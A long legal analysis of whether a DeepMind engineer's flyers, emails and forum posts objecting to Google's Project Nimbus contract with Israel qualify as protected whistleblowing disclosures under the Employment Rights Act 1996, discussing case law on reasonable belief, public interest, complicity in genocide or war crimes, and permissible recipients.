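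A claimant who relies on this context must also explain it in the claim form and in evidence, so that the employer can dispute it. Ms Kilraine argued on appeal that her letter should be read with her other complaints, but the Court of Appeal refused because neither she nor her lawyers had identified which facts those complaints would add. The engineer therefore has to identify particular posts and emails, with their dates and recipients.

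### Telling people what they already know

Google might argue that its staff already knew the information in the flyers. By 2025 that would have been largely true of the contract itself. Breese dates the $1.2 billion agreement, which Google and Amazon share, to 2021. In October of that year, more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed a letter condemning it, according to Computer Weekly. Fortune (2024) described staff pointing to a TIME report that Google supplied cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, and also covered Google's dismissal of employees after protests over the contract.

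Under section 43L(3) of the Act, if the recipient already knows the information, "disclosure" means bringing it to their attention. Without this rule, an employer could escape liability by proving that it already knew about its own wrongdoing, and a worker who reported a danger that managers were ignoring would have no protection.

A colleague who had read every article about Nimbus could therefore still receive a disclosure about it. McFarlane noted that in *Cavendish Munro* the EAT distinguished disclosing information from communicating it, and Google might argue that repeating the news is only communication. But the section requires only drawing the reader's attention to the information, which a flyer on a desk does.

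Under section 43L(3), a message can disclose information that its reader already knows. The message must still contain that information, or refer to it clearly enough to bring it to the reader's attention, so the section does not make the question about paychecks a disclosure. Whether the Act accepts colleagues as recipients is a separate issue.

### What he believed about the law

The engineer does not have to prove that Google broke the law. The Court of Appeal's 2007 decision in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* shows how mistaken a whistleblower can be about the law and still have a claim. Mr Babula, an American lecturer, learned from students that his predecessor had divided a class into Muslims and non-Muslims and told the Muslims he wished for an attack like that of 11 September 2001 in London. Mr Babula reported this to the college and later to the police, believing it was the crime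 of inciting racial hatred. The employment tribunal struck out his whistleblowing case because the remarks amounted at most to inciting religious hatred, which was not a crime in England at the time.

The Court of Appeal reinstated the case. A worker's belief can be reasonable even if he is wrong about the facts or the facts he reports would not be an offence in law. The court thought it unrealistic to expect people in shops and offices to know the criminal law in detail. It also overruled *Kraus v Penna*, in which the EAT had held that a worker could not rely on a legal obligation that did not exist.

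The engineer says that Google failed in a duty to prevent genocide, but lawyers disagree about whether a private company owes any such duty. Under *Babula*, he could lose that argument and still have made a qualifying disclosure, as long as he reasonably believed that Google was breaking a legal obligation.

The engineer needs to have believed, when he sent the messages, that Google was breaking the law. Ms Kilraine's case on her email failed partly because her barrister first named a legal duty at the hearing, and the tribunal had nothing to suggest that she had one in mind when she wrote. The engineer did not need to cite a treaty on his flyers, but his lawyers will want evidence from 2025 that he was thinking about Google's legal position. The flyer accuses the armed forces of genocide and Google of supplying them, which is equally consistent with a belief that Google was breaking the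 law and a belief that it was behaving immorally.

Whether his belief was reasonable depends partly on his expertise. In *Korashi* (2012), a case about a hospital doctor, the EAT held that the tribunal should consider what someone with the whistleblower's knowledge and training would have believed. A research engineer at DeepMind may have been able to find out which of the laboratory's models reached Google's cloud customers, and if he could have checked but did not, Google will ask why.

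He could have relied on a fair amount of public material. Breese reports that the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from denying service to particular Israeli government bodies, which would make it harder for Google to keep the army out. NDTV notes that Israeli officials had credited advanced technology with helping "phenomenal things happen in combat". In July 2025 the United Nations special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, an independent expert, published a report calling on technology companies to stop their work there immediately. According to Computer Weekly, the report named Google's parent company, Alphabet, among those that should have withdrawn long before. The report can support his belief only for messages he sent after it was published, and the press accounts do not date the flyers.

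Against this, Breese quotes a Google spokesperson's statement that work under the contract is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. An employee may reasonably disbelieve his employer, but a tribunal would expect the engineer to explain why he did. The statement also leaves room for less sensitive military work, so it does not flatly contradict what he says about the supply. It counts more against the words "military AI" than against the claim that Google had the Israeli military as a customer.

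### Was it in the public interest?

Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013 to exclude most complaints by workers about breaches of their own employment contracts. The EAT had held in *Parkins v Sodexho* (2002) that such a complaint could be a qualifying disclosure, so a private pay dispute could count as whistleblowing.

The leading case on the new words is *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017). Mr Nurmohamed, who ran an estate agency's Mayfair office, told senior colleagues that the firm was misstating its costs by two to three million pounds. He believed it was doing so to reduce the commission owed to about 100 senior managers, including him. The firm argued that a dispute over managers' commission was a private matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the employment tribunal's finding that he reasonably believed his disclosure was in the public interest, even though he was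 mainly concerned about his own pay.

Lord Justice Underhill accepted four factors as useful, without making them a fixed test:

- how many people's interests the disclosure served
- what those interests were, and how badly the wrongdoing affected them
- the nature of the wrongdoing, including whether it was deliberate
- who the alleged wrongdoer was, since the public has more of an interest in a large or prominent organisation

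All four factors favour the engineer. If he believed the claims in the flyers, he believed that the wrongdoing affected the lives of civilians and involved one of the largest companies in the world. The factors would have to be applied carefully to his messages, because the law requires him to have believed that *making the disclosure* was in the public interest, not only that the war was a matter of public concern. Google could question what the public gained from flyers that repeated newspaper reports to its own staff. He could reply that those staff built the technology, and that several hundred of them had already petitioned to change the policy.

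Underhill held that serving the public need not be the worker's main motive, and that a worker can justify his belief with reasons that did not occur to him at the time. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also notes that the legislation does not require good faith. The engineer's Palestinian heritage, his anger at the company and his wish to recruit colleagues to a union therefore do not prevent his messages from qualifying.

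### Criticism of the dropped pledge

As well as writing about Gaza, he sent emails attacking Google's decision to drop the AI pledge. An email reporting that decision would contain information, but the information would not tend to show any of the wrongs listed in whistleblowing law, because the pledge was voluntary.

In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), a broker had complained that her managing director was messaging clients under her name. She won in the employment tribunal, but the EAT allowed the firm's appeal because the tribunal had not identified the legal obligation at issue. Mrs Justice Slade observed that people may think conduct wrong because it is immoral or breaks guidance, even if it breaches no legal obligation. By that reasoning, an email saying that DeepMind had betrayed its founding ideals would not allege a breach of a legal obligation.

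Another problem is that the petition asked Google to reverse its decision. In *Everett Financial Management v Murrell*, an EAT case from the early 2000s, dealers at a finance firm had signed a petition asking for an assurance that they were not being drawn into anything unlawful. The EAT held that they had expressed a concern but had not disclosed any information. A request to restore a policy is even less of an accusation than the dealers' petition was.

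The engineer could argue that the change made future wrongdoing likely, because a company has little reason to drop a promise not to build weapons unless it expects to build some. But in *Kraus* the EAT read "likely" as more probable than not, and tribunals still follow that part of the decision. The new principles kept the undertaking on international law, so by themselves they make unlawful projects possible but not probable.

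*Babula* might help him if he mistakenly thought the pledge was legally binding, but that belief would be hard to call reasonable when he was campaigning for the company to readopt the pledge. He would do better to treat the policy change as background to the supply of services to Israel. An email saying that Google had dropped the pledge could qualify if it also said that Google was already supplying a particular military and described what that military was doing with the technology.

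The same distinction affects how much his meetings with human resources help his whistleblowing claims. Messages linking Google to the war have some prospect of being qualifying disclosures. But if the notes of the meetings show that the managers were concerned mainly with his criticism of the new principles, the notes will give those claims little support.

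## Could Google's conduct count as a breach of law?

Supplying technology to an army at war is usually lawful, so the engineer has to point to a law that he believed someone was breaking. According to Foxglove, he cites the duty to prevent genocide under international law. This is an awkward choice because that duty falls on states. He could more easily argue that Google was helping an army commit crimes, because English criminal law applies to individuals and, with some complications, to companies.

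### Who has to prevent genocide?

*Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B* requires a disclosure about a broken legal obligation to concern one to which the alleged wrongdoer "is subject". If Google is not subject to the duty to prevent genocide, it cannot have broken that duty.

The duty comes from the Genocide Convention of 1948. The Convention defines genocide as any of five kinds of act, including killing, if the aim is to destroy all or part of a group defined by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. In Article I the "Contracting Parties", which can only be states, undertake to prevent and punish genocide.

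The leading case on the duty to prevent genocide is *Bosnia v Serbia* (2007), in which the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, held that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), a High Court judgment about British parts for Israeli fighter jets, includes the main passage. A state's duty to act begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. It must then use every means reasonably available to it, though it need not succeed. How much it must do depends largely on its influence over the people likely to commit genocide, which in turn depends on such things as distance and political ties. It breaks the duty only if genocide takes place.

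The court was describing a duty that states owe. Someone inside a company that runs an army's computer systems could understandably think the duty should apply there too, because such a company might have more influence over that army than most governments do.

English law does not extend the duty to prevent genocide to companies. A treaty creates no obligations for private people here unless Parliament legislates, as Lord Oliver explained in a 1990 case quoted by Males and Steyn. Customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, can shape the common law more directly. Males and Steyn accepted that preventing genocide can be regarded as a customary duty, but found it unclear how far one state must act to stop another. They had no reason to consider whether companies have such a duty.

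The *International Criminal Court Act 2001, Part 5* (2001) makes genocide a crime and includes a narrow duty to prevent. A military commander or other superior can be guilty of crimes committed by people under their effective control if they knew of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to stop them. Nobody suggests that Google has this kind of control over Israeli soldiers.

### How he could answer

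The engineer's simplest answer is that *Babula* protects reasonable mistakes about the law. Google would reply that Article I is a single sentence, and that anyone who looked it up would see that states make the promise. But the engineer is not a lawyer, and in July 2025 a UN expert had directly called on technology companies to stop their work in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Someone who read that might reasonably conclude that the law required the companies to stop.

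He could also argue that the wrongdoer does not have to be Google. In *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* (2008), a teacher recognised a man whom the police wanted to question about a rape and told them that the man had applied to join a course. The EAT held that a worker can make a qualifying disclosure about someone other than the employer. On his flyers the engineer accused armed forces of genocide, and Israel is bound by the Convention. However, section 43B does not settle whether a foreign state is a "person" under that section. Another difficulty is that Foxglove's account of the claim concerns only Google's failure.

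### Helping to commit a crime

Section 43B separately covers information tending to show a crime, without mentioning who commits it. The published accounts do not report that the engineer relies on this provision, but it fits his stated belief that no one should be *complicit* in war crimes.

*Jurisdiction to Try International Crimes* (Howarth, 2023) lists four statutes under which the Crown Court can try war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture. One of the two most relevant here, the International Criminal Court Act 2001, makes it an offence to commit genocide, a crime against humanity or a war crime, or to help someone else do so. Helping includes aiding, abetting, counselling and procuring. The maximum sentence is 30 years, or life if the offence involved murder. No prosecution can begin without the Attorney General's consent.

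The Act is relevant to a London office because, unusually, a person in England can be guilty of helping with a war crime abroad even where the Act does not cover the main perpetrator. The table applies the rules to some simple cases, leaving aside people subject to British military law.

| Conduct | Is it an offence under the 2001 Act? |
|---|---|
| A foreign soldier who has never lived in the UK commits a war crime in Gaza | Not unless the soldier later becomes a UK resident |
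| A British citizen commits a war crime in Gaza | Yes |
| Anyone in London, of any nationality, criminally assists the foreign soldier | Yes |
| A British citizen or UK resident assists from another country | Yes |
| A foreign citizen living in California assists from there | Not unless part of the assistance took place in England or Wales, or the person later becomes a UK resident |

The Geneva Conventions Act 1957 applies more widely, to anyone of any nationality, inside or outside the UK, who commits or assists a "grave breach" of the conventions that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. Grave breaches include wilful killing and extensive destruction of property without military necessity. In principle, then, an executive acting entirely from California could commit an offence under the Act.

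In February 2026 Parliament debated an amendment that would have removed the nationality and residence limits from the 2001 Act (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The debate came too late to affect what the engineer could reasonably have believed in 2025.

### What a supplier has to know

Someone who sells a thing that a customer uses in a crime is liable as an accessory only if the seller intended to assist and knew any existing facts that made the customer's conduct criminal. The seller need not have wanted the crime to happen. The Supreme Court restated these ordinary English rules in *R v Jogee* (2016) and gave the example of an arms supplier, who might intend to help a customer without being sure what the customer would do.

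It is harder to convict a supplier of complicity in genocide than in war crimes, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government large quantities of a chemical that it used to make mustard gas, and it attacked Kurdish and Iranian civilians with the gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes but acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any intent to destroy the Kurds as a group.

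That supplier dealt in an ingredient of poison gas, whereas Google provides general cloud computing that a ministry might use for payroll or for choosing targets. A prosecutor would have to show what somebody at Google knew about the actual use. In *Al-Haq* the claimant argued that British factory workers who made fighter-jet parts could be accessories to Israeli war crimes if they knew how the recipients would use them. Males and Steyn thought this seemed "far-fetched" and expected that the necessary state of mind would be hard to prove. Google's lawyers would no doubt quote that remark, but it helps Google less than it appears to, because a company negotiating directly with a defence ministry may know far more about the end use than a factory worker does, and the judges expressly left actual criminal liability to the criminal courts.

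### Can a company be guilty?

In English statutes, a "person" normally includes a company, so the 2001 Act can apply to one. It is less clear whether the Act covers a company's conduct abroad. A "United Kingdom national" must be an individual, but a "United Kingdom resident" is any person resident in the UK, which might include a company based in London. This matters only if none of the assistance took place in England or Wales.

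Attributing a guilty mind to a company is the bigger problem. When the engineer distributed his flyers, a company was generally guilty of an offence like this only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed it, a test described in HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Very few people in a business as large as Google would have met that test. From December 2023, Parliament had allowed a senior manager's offence to count as the company's for economic crimes, but this change did not cover war crimes.

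The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the easier test to every offence. According to TLT's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it applies to conduct on or after 29 June 2026. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions rather than their job title, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A DeepMind employee who made the same allegations today would therefore have a better argument that the company itself was committing an offence.

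An older rule might also have protected Google in 2025. English courts have held that a company cannot stand trial for an offence whose only penalty is imprisonment. The traditional example is murder, and the 2001 Act requires courts to deal with offences involving murder as they would murder itself.

These obstacles would matter much less in an employment tribunal than in a criminal prosecution. The engineer satisfies this part of section 43B if he reasonably believed that a Google executive or an Israeli officer was committing a crime, even if no company could be convicted.

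### Crimes in another country

Section 43B(2) covers wrongs abroad and breaches of foreign law, so an English tribunal need not decide whether the 2001 Act covered a particular pilot's conduct over Gaza. The engineer can also rely on foreign criminal law, such as Israel's 1950 statute against genocide.

The subsection helps him less with the duty to prevent genocide, because it refers to the law of the UK or of "any other country or territory", and international law is not the law of any country. Google might therefore argue that a purely international duty falls outside section 43B. The better reading is probably that Parliament wrote the subsection to widen the protection, and that "any legal obligation" in the main definition is broad enough to include an international one. He would still have to show that he reasonably believed Google was subject to that duty.

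### Guidance from the UN

Much of the public criticism of technology companies over Gaza rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN's Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They call on companies to avoid contributing to human rights abuses, to investigate the effects of their business (known as due diligence), and to act on what they find. They are not binding law and are expressly not intended to create new legal obligations.

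A post saying only that Google had failed to carry out proper due diligence would therefore probably describe a breach of guidance. So would a post saying that Google had ignored its own published commitment to human rights. But the principles advise companies to treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance. The engineer could cite that advice to show why a reasonable person would think the law was involved, though it would help only if he had known about it at the time.

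### How exactly must he identify the law?

Google may argue that the engineer's objection was moral and that he only later framed it as a legal one. It would rely on *Eiger Securities LLP v Korshunova* (Slade, 2016), which concerned a broker whose managing director traded under her name. The employment tribunal had found that the broker, Miss Korshunova, believed there "must be a legal obligation" to tell clients whom they were dealing with. The firm's compliance advisers had concluded there was none, and the industry guide she produced at the hearing described sharing passwords only as poor practice.

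Mrs Justice Slade held that a tribunal must first identify the obligation the worker had in mind, because otherwise it cannot judge whether the worker's belief in a breach was reasonable. The description of the obligation "does not have to be detailed or precise".

Obvious cases are an exception, which Slade illustrated with *Bolton School v Evans* (2006). A teacher had broken into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. He did not name a statute, but anyone could see that pupils' private information might reach the wrong people and that the school might be liable. Impersonating a colleague in a trading chat was less obviously unlawful.

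*Korshunova* and *Babula* are consistent if read as addressing two successive questions. The tribunal first asks what law the worker thought someone was breaking, and then whether that belief was reasonable. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable, but a worker who had no law in mind fails at the first question. Mr Babula had a specific crime in mind and was wrong about whether it covered the lecturer's remarks.

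The engineer is better placed than Miss Korshunova was. The duty to prevent genocide has an identifiable source, even if it binds somebody else. Most people also know that genocide is a crime, so he could reasonably argue that accusing Google of helping to commit it is an obvious case. Google would say that people often use "genocide" as a moral condemnation, and that colleagues who read a flyer ending with a question about their pay would have taken it that way. Any email from 2025 in which he wrote about complicity, prosecution or the Convention would be a good answer to that argument.

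To be safe, his lawyers should plead both the duty to prevent genocide and the crime of assisting genocide or war crimes. If the claim form mentions only the duty, he may need the tribunal's permission to add the crime later.

### What he could have known by autumn 2025

Whether his belief was reasonable depends on what he knew when he sent each message. Much had already been published about Project Nimbus, though not all of it proves what campaigners think it does. Breese describes training materials, leaked to The Intercept in 2022, which showed that Israeli state departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's full range of cloud AI tools, including face detection and object tracking. The materials are evidence of which tools the ministry could use, but not of how it used them.

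Breese also writes that the ministry used these tools to identify and watch Palestinians, citing the New York Times among others. But the Times article, from March 2024, described Israeli intelligence officers using Google Photos, a free consumer service, so it is weak evidence about Nimbus.

Reporting on weapons makers would help him more. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. That article appeared a year after the engineer's job ended, but The Intercept had covered the weapons manufacturers in May 2024. A year later it reported on internal files showing Google had worried that it could not control how Israel used the service. If the engineer had read that later report, he could say that Google itself had seen the risk.

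Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at sensitive military workloads. Breese dates this statement to 2026, but the TIME article Breese links to is from April 2024, so the engineer could have read it before he wrote his flyers. If he knew of the statement and had evidence against it, that would help him show he had thought the matter through.

Some of his best evidence on Israel's conduct comes from the British government. In September 2024 it suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. As Males and Steyn recount, ministers had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law, the law that governs how armies fight, and saw a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations. The Foreign Secretary called this the only conclusion open to him. Two months later the International Criminal Court issued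 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. It would be hard to call an engineer unreasonable for suspecting war crimes when his own government had identified the risk of them.

The same government did not believe Israel was committing genocide. Its officials accepted that the killing and destruction in Gaza could satisfy the physical part of the definition. But they decided that intent was missing, because an intensive military campaign in a crowded city against an enemy that hid among civilians could explain the harm. In July 2024 they noted that they had seen no evidence of Israel deliberately targeting civilian women or children.

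A UN special rapporteur's July 2025 report accused Israel of genocide and named Alphabet, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. Computer Weekly quotes the rapporteur as saying that "repression of Palestinians has become progressively automated" through technologies including cloud computing and AI targeting systems. A special rapporteur is not a judge, so the report does not prove that Google broke the law, but it makes it harder to say that the engineer invented the connection between Google and the alleged abuses.

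On 16 September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry, chaired by the former international judge Navi Pillay, concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, and that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The commission also urged states to ensure that companies under their jurisdiction were not assisting genocide. This treats companies as possible accomplices but leaves the duty to prevent genocide with governments. Israel rejected the report as distorted and false. The commission is not a court either, but it had investigated for much longer than any engineer could.

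The date he stopped distributing flyers could matter a great deal. He could have relied on the commission's finding if he was still distributing them in October, as Foxglove's timeline allows, but not if he stopped in early September.

The engineer's belief in September 2025 cannot have rested on two later developments. On 29 October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to tip off Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data. In April 2026 Google signed its classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Later evidence can still be relevant, since the EAT accepted in *Darnton v University of Surrey* (2003) that the truth of an allegation can help show whether it was reasonable to believe it. But these two developments do little to show that his allegation was true, because the code concerned access to data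 and the contract was with the US military rather than Israel's.

### Why the tribunal need not rule on genocide

Google might cite *Al-Haq* to argue that an English tribunal should not decide these questions. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the government's decision to leave some F-35 fighter-jet parts out of the September 2024 suspension. The parts went into a shared international supply from which Israel could draw. The government said it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, on which NATO depends.

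The High Court refused to let the challenge go ahead. The judges, Males and Steyn, noted that no court had found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. They would have had to decide that themselves to rule on whether the UK had broken its duty to prevent genocide, and a ruling against the government would have amounted to condemning Israel. They held that UK courts cannot normally apply treaties that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and that judgments about defence and foreign relations belong to ministers. Johnson (2025), in *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, quotes them calling the subject an "acutely sensitive and political issue". Three Court of Appeal judges refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025 (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025).

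The engineer's case is different because Parliament, in section 43B, requires tribunals to decide what an employee reasonably believed. A judge can find that a nurse reasonably suspected a colleague of theft without convicting the colleague, and could likewise find that an engineer reasonably suspected war crimes without ruling that anyone committed them. The tribunal would also not be reviewing a decision about national defence.

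If passed, the Genocide Determination Bill would allow the High Court, but not employment tribunals, to make preliminary findings of genocide or of a serious risk of it. The bill was due for its third reading on 11 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Genocide Determination Bill* (2026).

*Al-Haq* may still influence how the hearing runs. The organisation's barristers insisted on presenting their evidence of genocide as an important part of the case, and the engineer may want to do the same. An employment judge would probably limit him to the articles, reports and internal documents he had seen before he wrote each message, because expert evidence prepared for the hearing would show little about what he reasonably believed in 2025.

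## Does telling colleagues count as whistleblowing?

Whistleblower protection also depends on whom the worker tells. Sections 43C to 43H of the Employment Rights Act 1996 list the accepted ways to make a disclosure, and none of them mentions colleagues. The engineer therefore has to argue either that telling Google's staff counted as telling Google, or that his messages met the stricter conditions for telling outsiders.

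### Whom a worker may tell

The conditions generally become stricter as the recipient gets further from the employer.

| Recipient | Section | What the worker must show, beyond a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | 43C | Nothing more |
| Another person or organisation that the worker reasonably believes is solely or mainly responsible for the failure | 43C | Nothing more |
| Someone else, under a procedure the employer has authorised | 43C | That he followed the procedure |
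| A legal adviser | 43D | That he was seeking legal advice |
| A regulator or other body on an official list | 43F | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that body's remit, and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
| Anyone | 43G | A reasonable belief that the information and any allegation are substantially true; no purpose of personal gain; one of three further conditions, given below; and that telling this recipient was reasonable in all the circumstances |
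| Anyone, if the failure is exceptionally serious | 43H | The same as for 43G, but without the three further conditions |

Section 43E covers disclosures to government ministers only if ministers appoint the employer or some of its members, so a Google employee cannot rely on it.

To use section 43G, the worker must satisfy at least one of these conditions:

- He reasonably believes that his employer will penalise him if he tells it or a listed regulator.
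- No listed regulator covers the matter, and he reasonably believes that evidence is likely to disappear if he tells his employer.
- He has already told his employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing.

The official list is long, but no regulator on it has general responsibility for war crimes. It includes MPs, but only for subjects that another listed body covers. It omits the police, so an employee who reported Google to them would normally have to rely on section 43G or 43H, as if he had gone to a newspaper.

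### Can a colleague stand in for the employer?

A company can receive a message only through a person, and the Act does not specify who can do so on its behalf. The closest appeal ruling is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Douglas v Birmingham City Council* (2003).

Miss Douglas was a classroom assistant at a primary school and sat on its governing body. When a teacher left, she objected to a plan to share the teacher's duties among existing staff, because an outside appointment would have given people from ethnic minorities a chance to apply. She spoke in confidence to a fellow governor, Mrs Canning, about what she saw as a lack of equal opportunities at the school. Mrs Canning advised her to raise a grievance with the head teacher, then told the head teacher about the conversation that evening. Miss Douglas wrote to the chair of governors to complain about Mrs Canning and the head teacher.

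The EAT held that Miss Douglas's letter was a disclosure to her employer, because she worked for the governing body and the chair led it. It held that her conversation with Mrs Canning was not, because she had gone to her for private advice and had not spoken to her as her employer.

This decision helps Google, because a school governor is closer to being the employer than most DeepMind engineers are, and telling one was still not enough. It also did not help Miss Douglas that her concerns reached the head teacher within hours. But the EAT relied on the conversation being private, and the engineer's flyers were not at all private. He could say that he wanted everyone at DeepMind, including managers, to read them.

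No appeal court appears to have decided whether a message to staff in general is a disclosure to the employer. Google would argue that Parliament made it easy to tell the employer because the employer can fix the problem, while an ordinary research engineer cannot cancel a cloud contract. The engineer would argue that Parliament wanted people to raise concerns inside an organisation before going outside, so it would be odd to treat a leaflet in DeepMind's kitchen like a call to a newspaper. Google probably has the better argument, because the Act's wording is "to his employer" and many colleagues are not the employer in any useful sense.

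### The same message in four places

Suppose the engineer had put the same allegations, with enough detail to count as information, in an email to a manager, a forum post, an email to colleagues and a flyer.

An email to his own manager, to human resources or to an executive in charge of the Israeli contract would satisfy section 43C with little argument. An email to a manager in an unrelated team is less certain to qualify. If his legal employer was a British subsidiary and he believed its American parent was responsible for Project Nimbus, he could also write to an executive at the parent, because section 43C covers telling whoever is responsible for the failure.

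A disclosure can be spoken, so his meetings with human resources may matter more than the flyers. If he said there which services Google supplied and how he believed the Israeli military used them, he was telling his employer, and that could be a protected disclosure even if nothing on the flyers was. None of the published accounts records what he said at the meetings.

A post on an internal forum that managers read is harder to classify, because managers can see a message that isn't addressed to them. A tribunal would probably look at how Google used the forum. If executives answered staff questions there, or the engineer tagged one of them, or a manager replied, he could fairly say he was talking to Google. His case would be much weaker if engineers used the forum to swap news and a manager happened to be a member.

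He would also need evidence that the relevant managers knew what the post said. In *Nicol v World Travel and Tourism Council and others* (2024), a case about an email to an outside human resources consultant, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the person who penalises a worker must know something of the substance of the disclosure, not just that the worker made one. A post that no manager opened would therefore not help him, even if section 43C covered it. If Google removed any of his posts, as Liguori says it removed hers, that might help show that someone with authority had read them.

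The discussion forum seems a poor fit for the part of section 43C that covers procedures authorised by the employer. That part is meant for arrangements such as a policy that sends staff to an outside helpline or a union representative, though *Douglas* left its scope undecided. Permission to talk does not amount to a procedure for reporting wrongdoing, and Google could add that a post which broke the forum's rules did not follow any procedure. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it has separate internal channels for concerns about AI safety and responsibility. A worker would be much safer reporting through one of those.

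An email that went only to colleagues would probably fail under section 43C, however serious its contents. Breese quotes one that Liguori wrote to her immediate team in August 2025, in which she asked how they could "do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus". If the mailing list includes a manager, as most team lists do, the sender can say that they told their employer at the same time as their colleagues. That may protect them for telling the manager, but Google could reply that it objected only to their telling the others.

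A flyer is the weakest of the four. The engineer did not choose who would pick it up, and its wording suggests he was writing for staff. The question about pay is addressed to an employee, and the main sentence refers to Google in the third person. He could answer that managers work in the same rooms and were bound to see it.

He might also rely on the rule about telling whoever is responsible, arguing that the flyers told his colleagues about their own part in the wrongdoing. But the rule would require him to have believed that the failure was solely or mainly theirs, and he blamed Google in his flyers.

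### The stricter routes

If the flyers were not a disclosure to Google, he must rely on section 43G or 43H. Both apply to disclosures to anyone, so they can cover colleagues, but he has to meet every condition of the section he relies on. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board*, an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, a hospital doctor lost his whistleblowing claims because each failed at least one of the Act's conditions.

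Nobody suggests that the engineer stood to gain personally from the flyers. The requirement of substantial truth is harder to meet. Under sections 43G and 43H, he must reasonably have believed that both parts of the flyer's main sentence, the genocide and Google's supply of military AI, were substantially true, not just that the information *tended to show* wrongdoing.

The UN commission's finding of genocide supports the first part for any flyers he distributed after it. The second part depends on what he knew about Google's services. "Military AI" is a strong term for general cloud tools that a defence ministry can use. But the word "substantially" allows some inaccuracy, and a judge might accept the description if he had good reason to think the army was using those tools in its operations.

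#### Is complicity in genocide exceptionally serious?

Under section 43H, the tribunal, not the engineer, decides whether the alleged wrongdoing is serious enough. Genocide plainly is. Google's best argument is that the tribunal must consider what the engineer accused Google itself of doing, and that selling software to a government is much less serious than killing people. But if he reasonably believed that Google was knowingly helping with genocide, the accusation is hardly less serious, since English law sets the same maximum sentence for helping with the crime as for committing it. If he believed only that Google had been careless about a customer, section 43H probably does not apply.

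Section 43H requires that the relevant failure *is* exceptionally serious. The tribunal would probably assess the seriousness of the wrong the engineer reasonably believed in, although the wording might seem to require him to prove that Google really was complicit in a genocide. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* defined "the relevant failure" by reference to the list of wrongs in section 43B, which includes wrongs that are only likely to happen, and a worker could not prove that a future wrong had taken place.

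#### Did he have grounds to go beyond his employer?

Section 43G requires one of the three further conditions, though not exceptional seriousness. Whether he meets one may depend on when he distributed each flyer. For the flyers he distributed before the meetings, he would need to show either that he had told management substantially the same thing in earlier messages or that he reasonably feared punishment for reporting it. Google would cite its stated tolerance of constructive debate as evidence that he had nothing to fear.

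The later flyers are more likely than the earlier ones to be protected under section 43G, because human resources had met with him by then. If he repeated his allegations at those meetings, he had already told his employer. If he left thinking that Google wanted him to stop, he also had some reason to fear a penalty, although discouragement is not quite a threat. However, the later flyers are also the ones that Google can most easily call disobedience.

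#### Was it reasonable to leaflet colleagues?

Both sections require the tribunal to consider all the circumstances, particularly who received the disclosure. Section 43G adds other factors, including how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing, and what the employer did or should have done about any earlier report.

Many of these favour the engineer. He kept the allegations inside the company's offices, which would normally harm Google less than going to the press. The contract was still running. No published account suggests that Google investigated what he said. The petition had shown that many colleagues cared about the subject, and some of them may have been able to decline work on the systems that worried him.

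On the other side, most of the people who found a flyer had no power over the contract, and Google had reporting channels that he may not have used. If a worker relies on having already told his employer, section 43G requires the tribunal to consider whether he followed any authorised procedure in doing so. The tribunal might also ask why he needed flyers when he could email the same colleagues with his evidence attached. He would have a good answer if Google had been deleting posts or had warned him not to use email.

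Under section 43G, the tribunal also considers whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. A slogan about a well-publicised contract is unlikely to have done so.

### The civil servant who went to the BBC

Josie Stewart's case against the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office is the most useful recent example of these stricter routes. A preliminary ruling by the Employment Tribunals (2023) sets out the facts.

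Stewart volunteered in the department's Afghan crisis centre for about two weeks in August and September 2021, after the Taliban took over Afghanistan. That December she gave BBC *Newsnight* an anonymous interview criticising the government's evacuation of Afghans who had helped it. She said she wanted to corroborate evidence that the government was publicly denying, which a former colleague, Raphael Marshall, had given to a parliamentary committee. The next month she sent the *Newsnight* journalist screenshots of two emails marked "Official Sensitive".

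On 27 January 2022 the journalist accidentally identified Stewart by tweeting images of the emails. The department suspended her within a week and then revoked her security clearances. It dismissed her that September because it had no job for someone without clearance. Since she had not made these disclosures to her employer, she had to rely on section 43G or 43H.

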